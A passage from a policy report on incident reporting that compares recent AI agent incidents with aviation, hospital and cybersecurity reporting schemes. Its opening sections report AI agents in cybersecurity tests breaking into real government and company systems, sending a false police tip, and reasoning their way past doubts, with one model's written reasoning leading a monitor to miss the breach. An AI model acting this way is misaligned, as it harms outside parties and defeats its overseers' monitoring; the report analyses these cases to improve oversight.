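These cases cannot settle how well sharing works. There are only about a dozen, and several have the same cause, so they are not independent evidence. They also include only cases that someone found and made public, whereas a breach that a warning prevented would leave no trace. For example, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July because of what it was finding, and nobody can know what its models would have done in the tests it called off. Many of the dates come from the developers themselves. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access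 to its transcripts and staff for an investigation, which should provide an outside check on its account.

### What OpenAI's disclosure set off

The response to OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July is the best evidence that sharing works. Anthropic began its review two days later and told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular had informed the other developers by the end of the month. Within about ten days, companies had used news of one kind of failure to find and close another, which dated back at least to January.

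The disclosure was useful because Anthropic learned from it what to look for. Breaches occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually late in a run and often after hundreds of steps. Irregular also points out that the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity by design, so ordinary monitoring tools flag the permitted attacks along with the forbidden ones. Anthropic's July search found six offending runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, so anyone reading transcripts at random was unlikely to find them.

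After finding the January case in August, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged. This search found the same four breaches and no others as serious. Anthropic then looked for milder misconduct and found the visa forms and the police tip.

In an even larger search, OpenAI is spending more than US$500,000 a day to check 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records for unintended activity by its agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). An AI system flags material for people to examine. Even so, OpenAI took at least six weeks to find the Medicare breach and about three months to find the one in New South Wales.

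In most of these cases, the longest delay came before the developer knew about the failure. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip and another nine to tell the police. A reporting deadline that runs from the day of discovery would shorten the nine days but not the 72. A public body could shorten the longer delay by sending every developer a description of the failure precise enough to search for. This would help small developers most, because they cannot spend half a million dollars a day looking for a problem nobody has described.

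### Anthropic's first explanation was partly wrong

A warning that goes out within days may contain the wrong lesson. In July Anthropic described its three breaches as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. It said the models had believed they were in a simulation because this was stated in their instructions. A public body that circulated this account would have given developers sound advice to check their test environments, but less reason to examine their models.

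In September Anthropic revised its view, saying it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it was given. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but attacked about as often as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

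Anthropic tested its breaches against new monitors that read a model's written reasoning. It found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught such behaviour. If a public body had recommended reasoning monitors to the whole industry in August, every firm that relied on them alone could have made the same mistake.

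Disconnecting tests from the internet is the obvious remedy, but Irregular argues that some tests need controlled access, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it shows less about what they could do with a model. Anthropic has moved some of its evaluations offline and stopped running others, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. This is sensible while it repairs its safeguards, but if every developer did the same permanently, they would all know less about how their models behave online.

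Anthropic also used the incidents to build new tests, including one based partly on the Hugging Face attack. Another reproduces the misconfigured exercise, in which the task can't be solved within the permitted systems. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in that test about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved in about 30% of cases. Anthropic had never run such a test before the breaches, and says its pre-release checks gave no warning of misconduct this serious. Other developers could use a similar test to look for the same weakness in their models. But a good score would be only weak evidence that a model is safe, because the test is a simulation and Anthropic is unsure how far the results apply to the real world.

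### Why others heard late

OpenAI mainly attributes its delays to the volume of data and its wish to be sure before contacting anyone. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, said that some governments want a thorough analysis first and others want to hear at once, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. This doesn't fully excuse the Medicare delay, since OpenAI had identified the breach in August but didn't write to Australia until 10 September. Lehane conceded that the company "should have been a lot faster". OpenAI did better with New South Wales, which it notified after a 48-hour review.

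OpenAI had sent its Medicare notice to a public mailbox. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised both the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice, and told Sam Altman of his "extreme concern". OpenAI then apologised, named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed, and set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). The government may have caused some of the delay, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays in Canberra too. A designated contact for such reports would have removed one excuse for both sides. OpenAI is now working with Australia on formal reporting protocols.

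Google gave a different reason for staying quiet. It told the three companies concerned but saw no need to tell the public, because its model had done no damage and its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). That reasoning holds only if the sole purpose of disclosure is to help victims. Other developers could also have learned from the case, because the model stopped and Google may know why. Irregular, the tester, held back its post-mortem until its customers had made their own statements. This was considerate towards them, but everyone else had to wait for the slowest customer before they could read Irregular's account.

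Anthropic did not name the organisations in its October report, partly at their request, and said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The police website's spam filter had caught the false tip before any investigator saw it. Philadelphia police still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026).

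Singapore, like the White House task force, wanted to be told about incidents sooner. On 13 October its home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said that his government and others had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. Two days later OpenAI promised to alert affected organisations in Singapore as soon as it was confident an incident had occurred. It set no deadline, and Lehane said the company was waiting to see whether Singapore would impose one.

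## Did sharing incident reports make flying safer?

Sharing reports has probably made flying safer, but nobody can say by how much. Some hazards disappeared because a pilot reported them and somebody passed the warning on. But the large fall in airline deaths since the 1990s has many other causes. Two recent disasters also happened even though people had relevant information beforehand. Airlines flying the Boeing 737 MAX had received a warning before the model's second crash, and the US government held records of thousands of close encounters before an airliner and a helicopter collided near Washington.

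### From a pilot's mistake to a warning

The FAA launched a reporting programme in spring 1975, a few months after the Flight 514 crash, and at first collected the reports itself. An early FAA form offered people protection from discipline if they reported an incident within five days. But the FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, and it recognised that this would discourage people from reporting, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. It therefore asked NASA, which has no power over licences, to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

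Suppose a captain misreads a clearance and descends too early, but lands safely. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) gives her ten days to send NASA a written report, counting from the mistake or from the day she knew or should have known about it. The FAA promises not to use her report against her. If it learns of the descent some other way, perhaps from radar, it can still find that she broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence. She gets this protection only if the mistake was inadvertent and the FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years. Crimes, accidents and events that reveal a lack of competence are not covered. Because she can't claim the protection once the ten days have passed, the captain has a reason to report even a mistake that the FAA may never discover.

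Two NASA analysts read the captain's report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Most of the analysts are current or former pilots, or former controllers and mechanics, and NASA does not let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline. They combine her report with any others about the same event, and may telephone her to clear up a detail, since a strip at the top of the form carries her name and contact details. NASA then date-stamps the strip and returns it to her as proof that she filed in time. It keeps no copy of the strip, removes anything in the text of the report that could identify her, and destroys the original report. The FAA says that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

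If the analysts see a hazard, they send a warning to whoever can remove it. They use an alert bulletin for urgent problems and a "For Your Information" notice for less urgent ones. NASA also raises some of these problems in a monthly teleconference with the FAA. NASA cannot order anyone to act, so the recipient decides whether to fix the problem. In 2023, after a notice about confusing pavement markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. After another notice, the FAA found that two of its charts disagreed about the direction of a holding pattern and said it would correct them. In Charlotte, the airport concluded that a ramp controller had given a crew the wrong instructions, and began working with its controllers on the problem.

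NASA chose these examples as successes, and the repairs are fairly small. Still, each report can be linked to a specific change, which isn't possible with most reporting schemes. Few reports lead to an alert. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250. Many of the rest are useful mainly as lessons for other pilots, shared through a public database and a monthly newsletter that typically gets more than 1.5 million reads a year.

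NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) also credits ASRS with a part in larger changes, including crew resource management, which trains crews to work together and speak up, and a 1981 rule against cockpit distractions at critical moments. Other people worked on these changes too, and NASA concedes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable".

### How airlines agree on fixes

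Pilots can report only what they notice, so the FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) combines the reports they file through their airlines with data from flight recorders. It also pools this information across airlines, which can reveal problems that a single airline might miss. One airline might attribute two collision warnings near an airport to bad luck, but if twenty airlines have each had two, there is probably a problem at the airport.

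The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a voluntary group of government agencies, airlines, manufacturers and unions, was set up in the late 1990s to decide what to do about such patterns. Its members work out what causes a type of accident, then compare possible remedies by how much risk each would remove and how hard it would be to introduce. They agree on the best ones, adopt them, and use the pooled data to check whether the risk has fallen. An airline that helped choose a remedy is more likely to pay for it without an order from the regulator. But a group that works by agreement may avoid remedies its members find expensive.

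The team claims that the fatality risk on US airlines fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. Incident reports can't account for all of this drop. The team chose many of its early remedies by studying crashes, and ASIAS began only in 2007. Meanwhile, airlines were buying newer aircraft with better terrain warnings and were improving their training. Fatal crashes are also so rare that one or two more or fewer can change the figure considerably.

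Later figures have the same problem. The accident rate for all US civil aviation, including private flying, fell from about 6.6 per 100,000 flight hours in 2010 to about 4.5 in 2024, according to NTSB data in Daleo's *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety*. But pilots could report to NASA throughout that period, so the figures include no comparison group without a reporting system.

Two studies of US airlines come closer to isolating the effect of learning. In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) examined accidents and incidents from 1983 to 1997. They found that airlines whose earlier accidents had more varied causes had fewer accidents later, mainly among airlines with a narrow range of operations. They argue that an airline with varied failures has to look harder for causes, while one that keeps seeing the same kind can settle for an easy answer such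 as pilot error. If they are right, a public body should circulate accounts of many different failures, even when most failures are of one type.

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) compared each airline with itself over time, using data from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without a clear warning of serious danger. The improvement after other airlines' accidents is good evidence that companies can learn from each other. The near-miss results are less encouraging, since a reporting scheme is most useful when it reveals a danger people would otherwise overlook.

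Neither study tested ASRS itself, and both are observational. An airline tends to have a better year after an unusually bad one, whether or not it has learned anything.

### The 737 MAX

A warning can fail even when it reaches everyone. In October 2018 a 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had caused the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Within about ten days Boeing and the FAA had warned airlines. The warnings described what pilots might see and told pilots to follow an existing procedure, which involved cutting power to the motor that moves the horizontal part of the tail.

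In March 2019 the same software pushed down the nose of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, again because of a bad sensor reading. The crew cut power to the motor that moved the tail surface, but they were flying too fast to move the surface by hand. They turned the power back on, the software pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people aboard. Regulators around the world then grounded the fleet.

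Boeing and the FAA had circulated a workaround before this crash, so a lack of circulation was not to blame. The workaround relied on pilots diagnosing the problem within seconds, and it left the fault in every aircraft. The warning may even have done some harm, if it made airlines and regulators more comfortable about keeping the MAX in service until Boeing changed the software. The airlines were easy to warn because they all flew the same type, but this also meant that all their aircraft had the same flaw.

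### The collision near Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines for American Airlines was about to land at Reagan National Airport (DCA) when it collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter. Both aircraft fell into the Potomac River, and all 67 people aboard died. Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, presented its analysis to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026). The NTSB, which is independent of the FAA, establishes the probable cause of accidents and recommends changes but cannot require them.

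The helicopter was following Route 4, which ran along the river at a maximum altitude of 200 feet. A helicopter at that height over the east bank would pass only about 75 feet below an aircraft landing on runway 33, the runway the jet was approaching. Further out over the water, the gap was even smaller. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

There had been warning signs for years. Between October 2021 and December 2024, a helicopter and an airliner near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of these cases they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, according to the Washington Examiner's *Potomac plane crash investigators recommend ‘urgent’ safety changes*. The circumstances were often similar to those of the crash. Axios' *NTSB "urgently" recommends permanent helicopter traffic restrictions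 near DCA* (2025) reported that the helicopter may have been above its altitude limit in half of the near collisions, and that two-thirds happened at night.

The organisations involved could each see part of this:

| Who | What they had | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|
| FAA air traffic managers | Nearly all the reports and radar data | Reviewed many sources but did not identify the risk |
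| ASIAS | Data on close encounters and collision warnings | Did not actively monitor them |
| PSA Airlines | Its own pilots' reports, and collision warnings from its own aircraft | Reviewed the warnings, often months later; had no access to the radar data |
| US Army | No flight-data monitoring for its helicopters | Did not join ASIAS or ask the FAA for data |
| Controllers at the airport | Reports and daily experience | Proposed moving Route 4 |

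FAA software that automatically flagged risky encounters produced 874 reports for the area around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers had reported several close calls in that period. The NTSB found that the reviewers relied on their own judgement and looked mainly for broken rules. This approach was likely to miss the problem, because a helicopter could obey every rule on Route 4 and still pass dangerously close to an airliner.

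Many helicopter crews did not know they had been in a close call. The jet's warning system could tell its pilots to climb or descend, but a helicopter without such a system received no alert, and the FAA had no established process for informing its operator. When one operator learned that its aircraft were setting off these alerts, it changed its procedures. This is direct evidence, though from only one case, that telling people about their own near misses can change what they do.

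The controllers had understood the danger and suggested ways to reduce it. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a working group at the control tower proposed moving or closing that part of the helicopter route. Members recalled that senior managers never explained why this didn't happen. The group also proposed marking "hotspots" on the helicopter chart to make pilots more careful, but the FAA refused because it used the term for hazards on the ground. Homendy said at the NTSB's January 2026 meeting that no one had listened for years, KTVZ reported.

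Controllers asked for a new route before the crash, and the 85 closest encounters were harder to dismiss than the rest. Still, the pattern is easier to see in hindsight. The 15,214 encounters occurred over a period with 944,179 flight operations, and many may have looked routine to controllers, who often let pilots keep their distance from other aircraft by sight. The FAA also had no standard definition of "too close", so it was hard to compare Washington with other airports or to tell whether the risk was growing.

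NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the absence of effective data sharing as a contributing factor. The probable cause includes the FAA's choice of route, its failure to review the available data and its failure to act on recommendations. Better circulation might have helped the Army and PSA, but the FAA already had most of the information, as well as the power to move the route.

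### Reform since the collision

The FAA removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025. It has also stopped controllers from relying solely on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft, according to WPXI's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*. The NTSB made 50 recommendations in its investigation, two of which deal directly with sharing incident information. It asked the FAA to publish a database of objectively defined close encounters and to tell the people involved in a near miss while the data are still available.

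The most contentious recommendation concerns ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft. The NTSB had recommended requiring it since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*. In November 2024, about two months before the collision, the FAA said it would not pursue further requirements of this kind. In a simulation of the accident, a system using ADS-B In would have first alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact. The system on board warned them only about 20 seconds before impact and did not show them where to look.

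In September 2026 the NTSB judged that 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations fell short, including the one on ADS-B In (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB*). Congress may require ADS-B In by law. The Senate and the House had passed competing bills, and on 17 November their transportation leaders agreed in principle to require it on civil aircraft in busy airspace. They had not yet agreed on the rules for military aircraft, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*. A day later, the National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed* warned that some hazards around the airport remained.

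### What could work for AI?

In aviation, one warning can help thousands of crews because airlines fly a few common types of aircraft under similar rules. Companies that build AI products also share a handful of models, but give them different tools, data and instructions. At NIST's May workshop, Turri (2026) pointed out in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* that AI failures depend heavily on this context, that updates and retraining can introduce new failures, and that it is hard to work out why a model behaved as it did. A warning about a misleading aviation chart stays relevant until somebody corrects the chart, but a warning about an AI model would need to specify the version, tools and permissions involved, and might be out of date within months.

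Pilots are also unusually good at reporting problems. They are trained, they know the rules, and an uncorrected hazard could kill them. A promise not to suspend their licences gives them a strong reason to report. AI engineers have no such licence and probably worry more about losing their jobs or exposing their employers to a lawsuit, so an AI reporting scheme would have to protect them against those risks instead.

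Turri suggests a de-identified channel through which engineers and whistleblowers could describe failures. NASA's method would suit this better than complete anonymity, because analysts could call an engineer to ask about the model's setup before deleting the name. But de-identification would be harder than in aviation, where thousands of pilots might have made the same mistake on approach to a busy airport. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so the details that make a report useful could reveal which one was involved.

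For AI agents, reports from people may matter less than automatic records like those in which Anthropic and OpenAI found some of this year's cases. These records could be as useless as the radar data from Washington if nobody is assigned to examine them. Developers would need to decide in advance what counts as a dangerous event, how many such events should trigger an investigation, and who must respond. They should also look for behaviour that was dangerous but permitted, which the FAA's reviewers tended to miss.

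The NTSB may be the hardest part of the aviation system to copy. It is independent enough to say that the regulator helped cause a crash, as it did after the Washington collision, even though the FAA had repeatedly failed to supply information it requested. The United States has no such investigator for AI, and the bills that would create one have not passed. Independence would matter because governments that investigate AI incidents can also contribute to them, as UK AISI did in July when agents went beyond the limits of its own test.

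The NTSB couldn't make the FAA require ADS-B In, but it publishes its recommendations and its assessment of each reply, so Congress and the victims' families could see what the FAA had declined to do. A public body that circulates AI warnings could also publish its assessments of developers' replies, even if it had no power to order a fix.

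## Why have hospitals learned less from their incident reports?

Hospitals have learned less than airlines mainly because they collect more reports than anyone can investigate, and because few reports change how staff work. Carl Macrae, a safety researcher, argued in 2016 that health services had copied aviation's habit of collecting reports but put too little effort into investigating them. Hospital reports also miss much of the harm patients suffer, as two American studies found by checking them against medical records.

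### England's national system

England set up its National Reporting and Learning System in 2003. A nurse who gave a patient the wrong dose would report the mistake to her own hospital. Staff there analysed the report, made it anonymous and sent it to the national system in a batch, according to *Patient Safety Incidents Involving Sick Children in Primary Care*, a study based on these records. NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* (2026) shows that in the system's last few years, incidents typically took 18 to 32 days to reach the national database.

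The national body used the reports to develop warnings and safety advice for the whole health service. Each alert set out what hospitals had to do and by when. Each hospital then declared that it had complied, which is weaker evidence than an inspector's visit to the ward.

NHS England closed the system in June 2024 because its infrastructure was ageing. The replacement, Learn from Patient Safety Events, receives records as soon as staff enter them. It accepts reports from patients and the public, and has categories for risks and examples of good care. From January to March 2026 it received 829,300 records, of which 804,069 described incidents, according to NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)* (2026). All 205 NHS trusts, the organisations that run England's hospitals, ambulances and mental health services, submitted records.

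That is about 8,900 incidents a day, roughly the number of reports NASA's aviation system received in all of February 2026. NASA has two analysts read every report. NHS England uses the recorded level of harm to decide which cases national reviewers should read first. The fatal and severe cases alone came to 7,737 in the quarter, or about 86 a day. Starting with them is sensible, but it leaves near misses until last, even though they reveal hazards before anyone gets hurt. About 64% of the incidents with a harm grade had caused no physical harm.

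Despite this volume, the database has large gaps. Only 573 of England's 6,235 general practices recorded an incident in those three months, and together they recorded 1,554. Organisations must notify the authorities of certain deaths and cases of severe harm, but recording most other incidents is voluntary. The change of system also left outsiders without regular national figures for two and a half years. NHS England published its last official statistics from the old database in October 2022 and did not resume publication until April 2025.

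### Do more reports mean more harm?

The change of system shows how misleading incident counts can be. The average number of fatal incidents recorded each month by hospitals and other providers rose from 558 under the old system to 1,273 under the new one, an increase of 128%, while incidents without harm rose by only 3%. NHS England thinks it unlikely that care had become so much more dangerous. Hospitals used to check the harm grade before they uploaded a report, whereas the new system takes records live. Staff were also unfamiliar with the new form and may have stopped recording some minor incidents. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has measured how much each contributed, and some of the rise could reflect a real increase in harm.

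Incident rates also vary widely between hospitals. In early 2026, general hospital trusts recorded between 9 and 124 incidents for every 1,000 days that patients spent in a bed. NHS England warns against judging a hospital's safety by its rate, because a low rate may mean that staff are failing to report incidents, and a high rate may mean that they are more open about them.

In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) tested whether these reporting rates indicate how safe a hospital is. They obtained 5.9 million reports made by 148 hospital trusts over a decade, and compared the trusts' reporting rates in 2011 with other measures of their performance. They found no link between reporting rates and death rates or patient satisfaction. The paper's summary also links more reporting to fewer legal claims, but in its tables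 the link with overall reporting rates is not statistically significant.

Reporting rates did vary with how trusts treated their staff. Trusts received more reports if their staff said managers encouraged reporting, kept reports confidential and told people what had changed as a result, and fewer if staff said managers punished people involved in incidents. All these correlations were weak, and a survey can't show which came first. Still, the correlations suggest the number of reports partly reflects how safe staff feel about reporting. At the time, England's hospital regulator was using reporting rates to help assess hospitals, which gave managers a reason to worry about the rate itself.

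The study does not prove that reporting is useless. Most incidents harm nobody, so a hospital could learn a lot from them without noticeably lowering its death rate. But *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations*, a commentary on patient safety research, cites long-running studies that found little evidence of care becoming safer, despite the millions of reports.

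### How much harm do the reports miss?

Somebody has to look for harm independently to find out how much goes unreported. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has done this twice. Its reviewers identified harm among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, and then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had picked it up. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) reports the results of the first study. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the main figures from the second, which came out in 2025.

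| | 2012 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients left hospital in | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Harm that hospitals captured | About 14% | About 35%; another 16% unclear |
| Captured events that hospitals investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of 48 |
| Captured events that led to changes | 5 of 40 | 11 of 48 |

All 189 hospitals in the first study had a reporting system, and managers relied on it heavily. But staff had reported only about one harmful event in seven. Managers said that staff had not thought there was anything to report in 62% of all the events, and had not reported another 25% even though they normally reported events of that kind. Only 5 of the 40 reported events led a hospital to change its policies, which implies that fewer than 2% of all the harmful events did.

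The improvement by 2025 is hard to interpret because the later study covered any system a hospital used to detect harm, whereas the earlier one covered only incident reports. Hospitals had found most of the captured events by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time. If those methods account for the improvement, hospitals got better results by searching for harm than by waiting for reports. The figures on investigations and changes come from only 40 and 48 events, so they can't establish a trend.

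The reporting systems were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm. In nearly half of the missed cases, staff did not regard the event as harm. Hospitals gave similar reasons for not investigating events they did capture, including that they were known complications or side effects. A known complication may be unavoidable in one patient, but if it becomes more common on a particular ward, there may be a fault that somebody could fix.

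Mandatory reporting did not work well either. Hospitals should have reported 15 of the 94 captured events to federal or state authorities but reported only five. The share of hospitalized Medicare patients who were harmed hardly changed between the two studies, from 27% in 2008 to 25% in 2018.

The inspector general has tried to get the health department to act on these findings, with limited success. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* recommended a shared definition of harm, and the agencies agreed but have not yet produced one. It also recommended that the agency that runs Medicare have inspectors prioritize the rule that hospitals must track harm and learn from it. The agency neither accepted nor rejected this recommendation, and the inspector general closed it unimplemented in November 2025.

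### Legal protection that hospitals don't trust

Congress had tried to make hospitals more willing to share their mistakes. Under a 2005 law, a hospital can choose to work with a Patient Safety Organization (PSO), usually a private body, which analyses its reports and suggests improvements. A court generally cannot force the hospital to hand over an account of a mistake that it wrote for its PSO. The patient's medical record has no such protection, so an injured patient can still use it in a lawsuit.

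By 2019, more than half of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization (PSO), and nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable. The main failure has been in sharing lessons nationally, according to HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025). PSOs can send reports to a national database, where a contractor removes identifying details and a federal agency publishes the trends, but only three PSOs sent reports in 2022. The database received 200,110 reports that year, while a single PSO told the inspector general it collects 500,000.

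One obstacle is that the database accepts only reports that use a standard set of federal definitions and forms. Of the 44 PSOs that said in a 2023 survey that they worked with hospitals, 23 used some version of these. Even their data may not be comparable, because some PSOs have altered the forms to suit themselves. Four of the five PSOs that the inspector general interviewed had done this, and the fifth did not use the forms.

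Hospitals also have to report the same event in different ways to different bodies. For example, Medicare collects data on patients' falls to adjust what it pays hospitals, but one PSO said those figures were of little use for preventing falls. Its hospitals had to collect separate data to learn why patients fell.

Many hospitals doubt that the legal protection will hold. State courts have interpreted the law differently, and some state inspectors have asked for documents that hospitals believed were confidential. Some hospitals also fear that the health department, which runs Medicare, would use reports in the national database to punish them, even though the contractor does not let the department see who sent a report. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, won their trust more easily.

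Stronger secrecy would also have drawbacks. Patient advocates told the inspector general that some hospitals may be sending reports to PSOs just to keep them from patients and their families. The inspector general did not establish whether this happens. A law that protected only the account of a mistake, and left the underlying facts available, would limit how much hospitals could withhold this way.

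Finally, hospitals and PSOs get little back from the national database. Experts said it mostly produces broad trends, such as how often each type of event occurs, which don't tell a hospital what to change. PSOs therefore have little reason to pay for converting their data, and without more data the analysis is unlikely to improve. The inspector general suggested letting each organisation run the same search on its own records and share only the results. This would ease worries about confidentiality, but someone would still have to decide which questions to ask. According to the list of recommendations in HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program*, the federal agency has since clarified the database's protections but has not finished aligning the programme with other safety work.

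### Potassium chloride and vincristine

Two British drug cases show why the content of a warning matters as much as its circulation. Doctors give potassium chloride to patients who are short of potassium, but the concentrated solution can stop the heart if injected undiluted. Wards used to keep it in small containers that were easy to confuse with containers of harmless salt water.

In July 2002 the National Patient Safety Agency told hospitals to remove potassium chloride concentrate from general wards, keep it in pharmacies and critical care units, and use ready-diluted bags wherever possible. Nurses on general wards could then no longer pick up the concentrate by mistake, though the danger remained in the units that still stocked it. The agency issued the alert before the national reporting system opened. A few deaths with a well-understood cause were enough to justify it, without a database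 of millions of reports.

Vincristine, a cancer drug, proved much harder to make safe. It treats leukaemia when doctors inject it into a vein, but it is almost always fatal if they inject it into the fluid around the spine. Some patients need vincristine in a vein and a different drug in the spine as part of the same treatment, and both drugs used to come in syringes that fitted a spinal needle. In 2000 the British government set a target to end deaths and paralysis from such mistakes by the end of 2001. But in January 2001 a doctor in Nottingham injected vincristine into the spine of Wayne Jowett, an 18-year-old leukaemia patient, who died the following month.

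People had known about the danger for decades. Hospitals relied on labels, training and checks, all of which could fail if a doctor was distracted or assumed a colleague had checked. Guidance after Jowett's death tightened these precautions, but similar deaths continued abroad, and the World Health Organization issued another warning in 2007. In 2008 the National Patient Safety Agency told hospitals treating adults and teenagers to supply vincristine in small infusion bags instead of syringes. A doctor expecting a syringe for a spinal injection is much less likely to use a bag by mistake. However, vincristine damages tissue if it leaks from a vein, and a drip gives it more time to leak than a quick injection does.

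The potassium alert removed the hazard from most wards, while the early vincristine warnings left the hazard in place and relied on staff to be more careful. Reminders can help when physical changes are not possible, or until they are made, but staff have to follow them every time and new staff have to learn them. NHS England still recorded 403 "never events", serious mistakes that it considers preventable, in the year to March 2026, according to Press Association figures in Vibe 107.6's *Gloves left inside patients and accidental organ removal among 403 never mistakes* (2026). In 17 cases a patient had a procedure intended for someone else. Never events are rare among the millions of operations the NHS performs, but these happened despite repeated guidance and a standard surgical checklist.

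### Device reports that doctors couldn't see

Sometimes a public body holds useful reports but doesn't let others read them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a public database of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. For about two decades it also let some manufacturers send summaries of well-known problems through a separate channel. This saved time for the companies and the FDA, which would have learned little from each additional report of a familiar fault.

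But the summaries did not appear in the public database. A surgeon who looked up a surgical stapler would have seen only a small share of the malfunctions the FDA knew about, and might have thought the device safer than it was. The FDA closed the channel and published the old records in 2019, after an investigation by Kaiser Health News. It could have kept the shorter reports and avoided most of this harm by publishing the totals for each device from the start.

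### Measuring what AI reports achieve

The number of reported AI incidents will probably rise as reporting laws take effect and developers search their logs more thoroughly, even if AI becomes no more dangerous. A fall could be worse news than a rise if it happened because developers were afraid to report. California's yearly summary would be easier to interpret if it stated how many agent runs each developer had searched and whether the developer had changed its search method.

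An independent check would help more. An outside evaluator could search a developer's records for incidents and count how many the developer had already found and reported, much as the inspector general did with hospitals. The evaluator would need automated searches like those Anthropic and OpenAI ran this year, and should choose the search terms itself, since the developer's terms might miss the same incidents again.

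The evaluator should also look at incidents that developers dismissed as normal. Hospital staff often failed to report harm because they regarded it as an expected complication. Similarly, Google did not disclose its model's test breaches because it believed they had done no damage. A developer that expects its agents to probe boundaries could stop treating each case as worth recording, even as the agents became better at getting past them.

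*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends that governments combine mandatory, voluntary and public reports about AI, explore collecting some data automatically, and set up an independent board to investigate significant incidents. The board may be the most important part, because England already accepts reports from staff and the public but doesn't have enough people to investigate them. A government with a small budget might learn more from 20 thorough investigations a year than from 20,000 reports that nobody reads closely.

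Whoever investigates should then check what developers have changed. After this year's breaches, a developer could tell its agents more clearly which systems are off limits, or block the connection to those systems. Clearer instructions may well help, but like the warnings about vincristine, they work only if they are followed every time. Blocking the connection is closer to taking potassium off the ward. Irregular reasonably objects that some tests need the internet, but developers could still restrict those tests to approved addresses. A public body could ask each developer which of these changes it has made, and then test whether an agent can still get out.

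## What have cybersecurity reporting schemes achieved?

Cybersecurity schemes have worked best for software flaws, where one repair can protect everyone who installs it. They have been less successful at passing on warnings about attackers, because a handful of organisations supply most of the warnings. The United States also had a board that investigated major breaches, but the government dismissed its members in January 2025. Nobody has worked out how many attacks any of these schemes prevented.

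### A flaw with a public number

Log4j is a free component that records what a program does. Developers have built it into millions of systems, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the panel of government and industry experts that investigated breaches. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately told Log4j's maintainers about a serious flaw. An attacker could take over a computer just by getting Log4j to record a specially written line of text.

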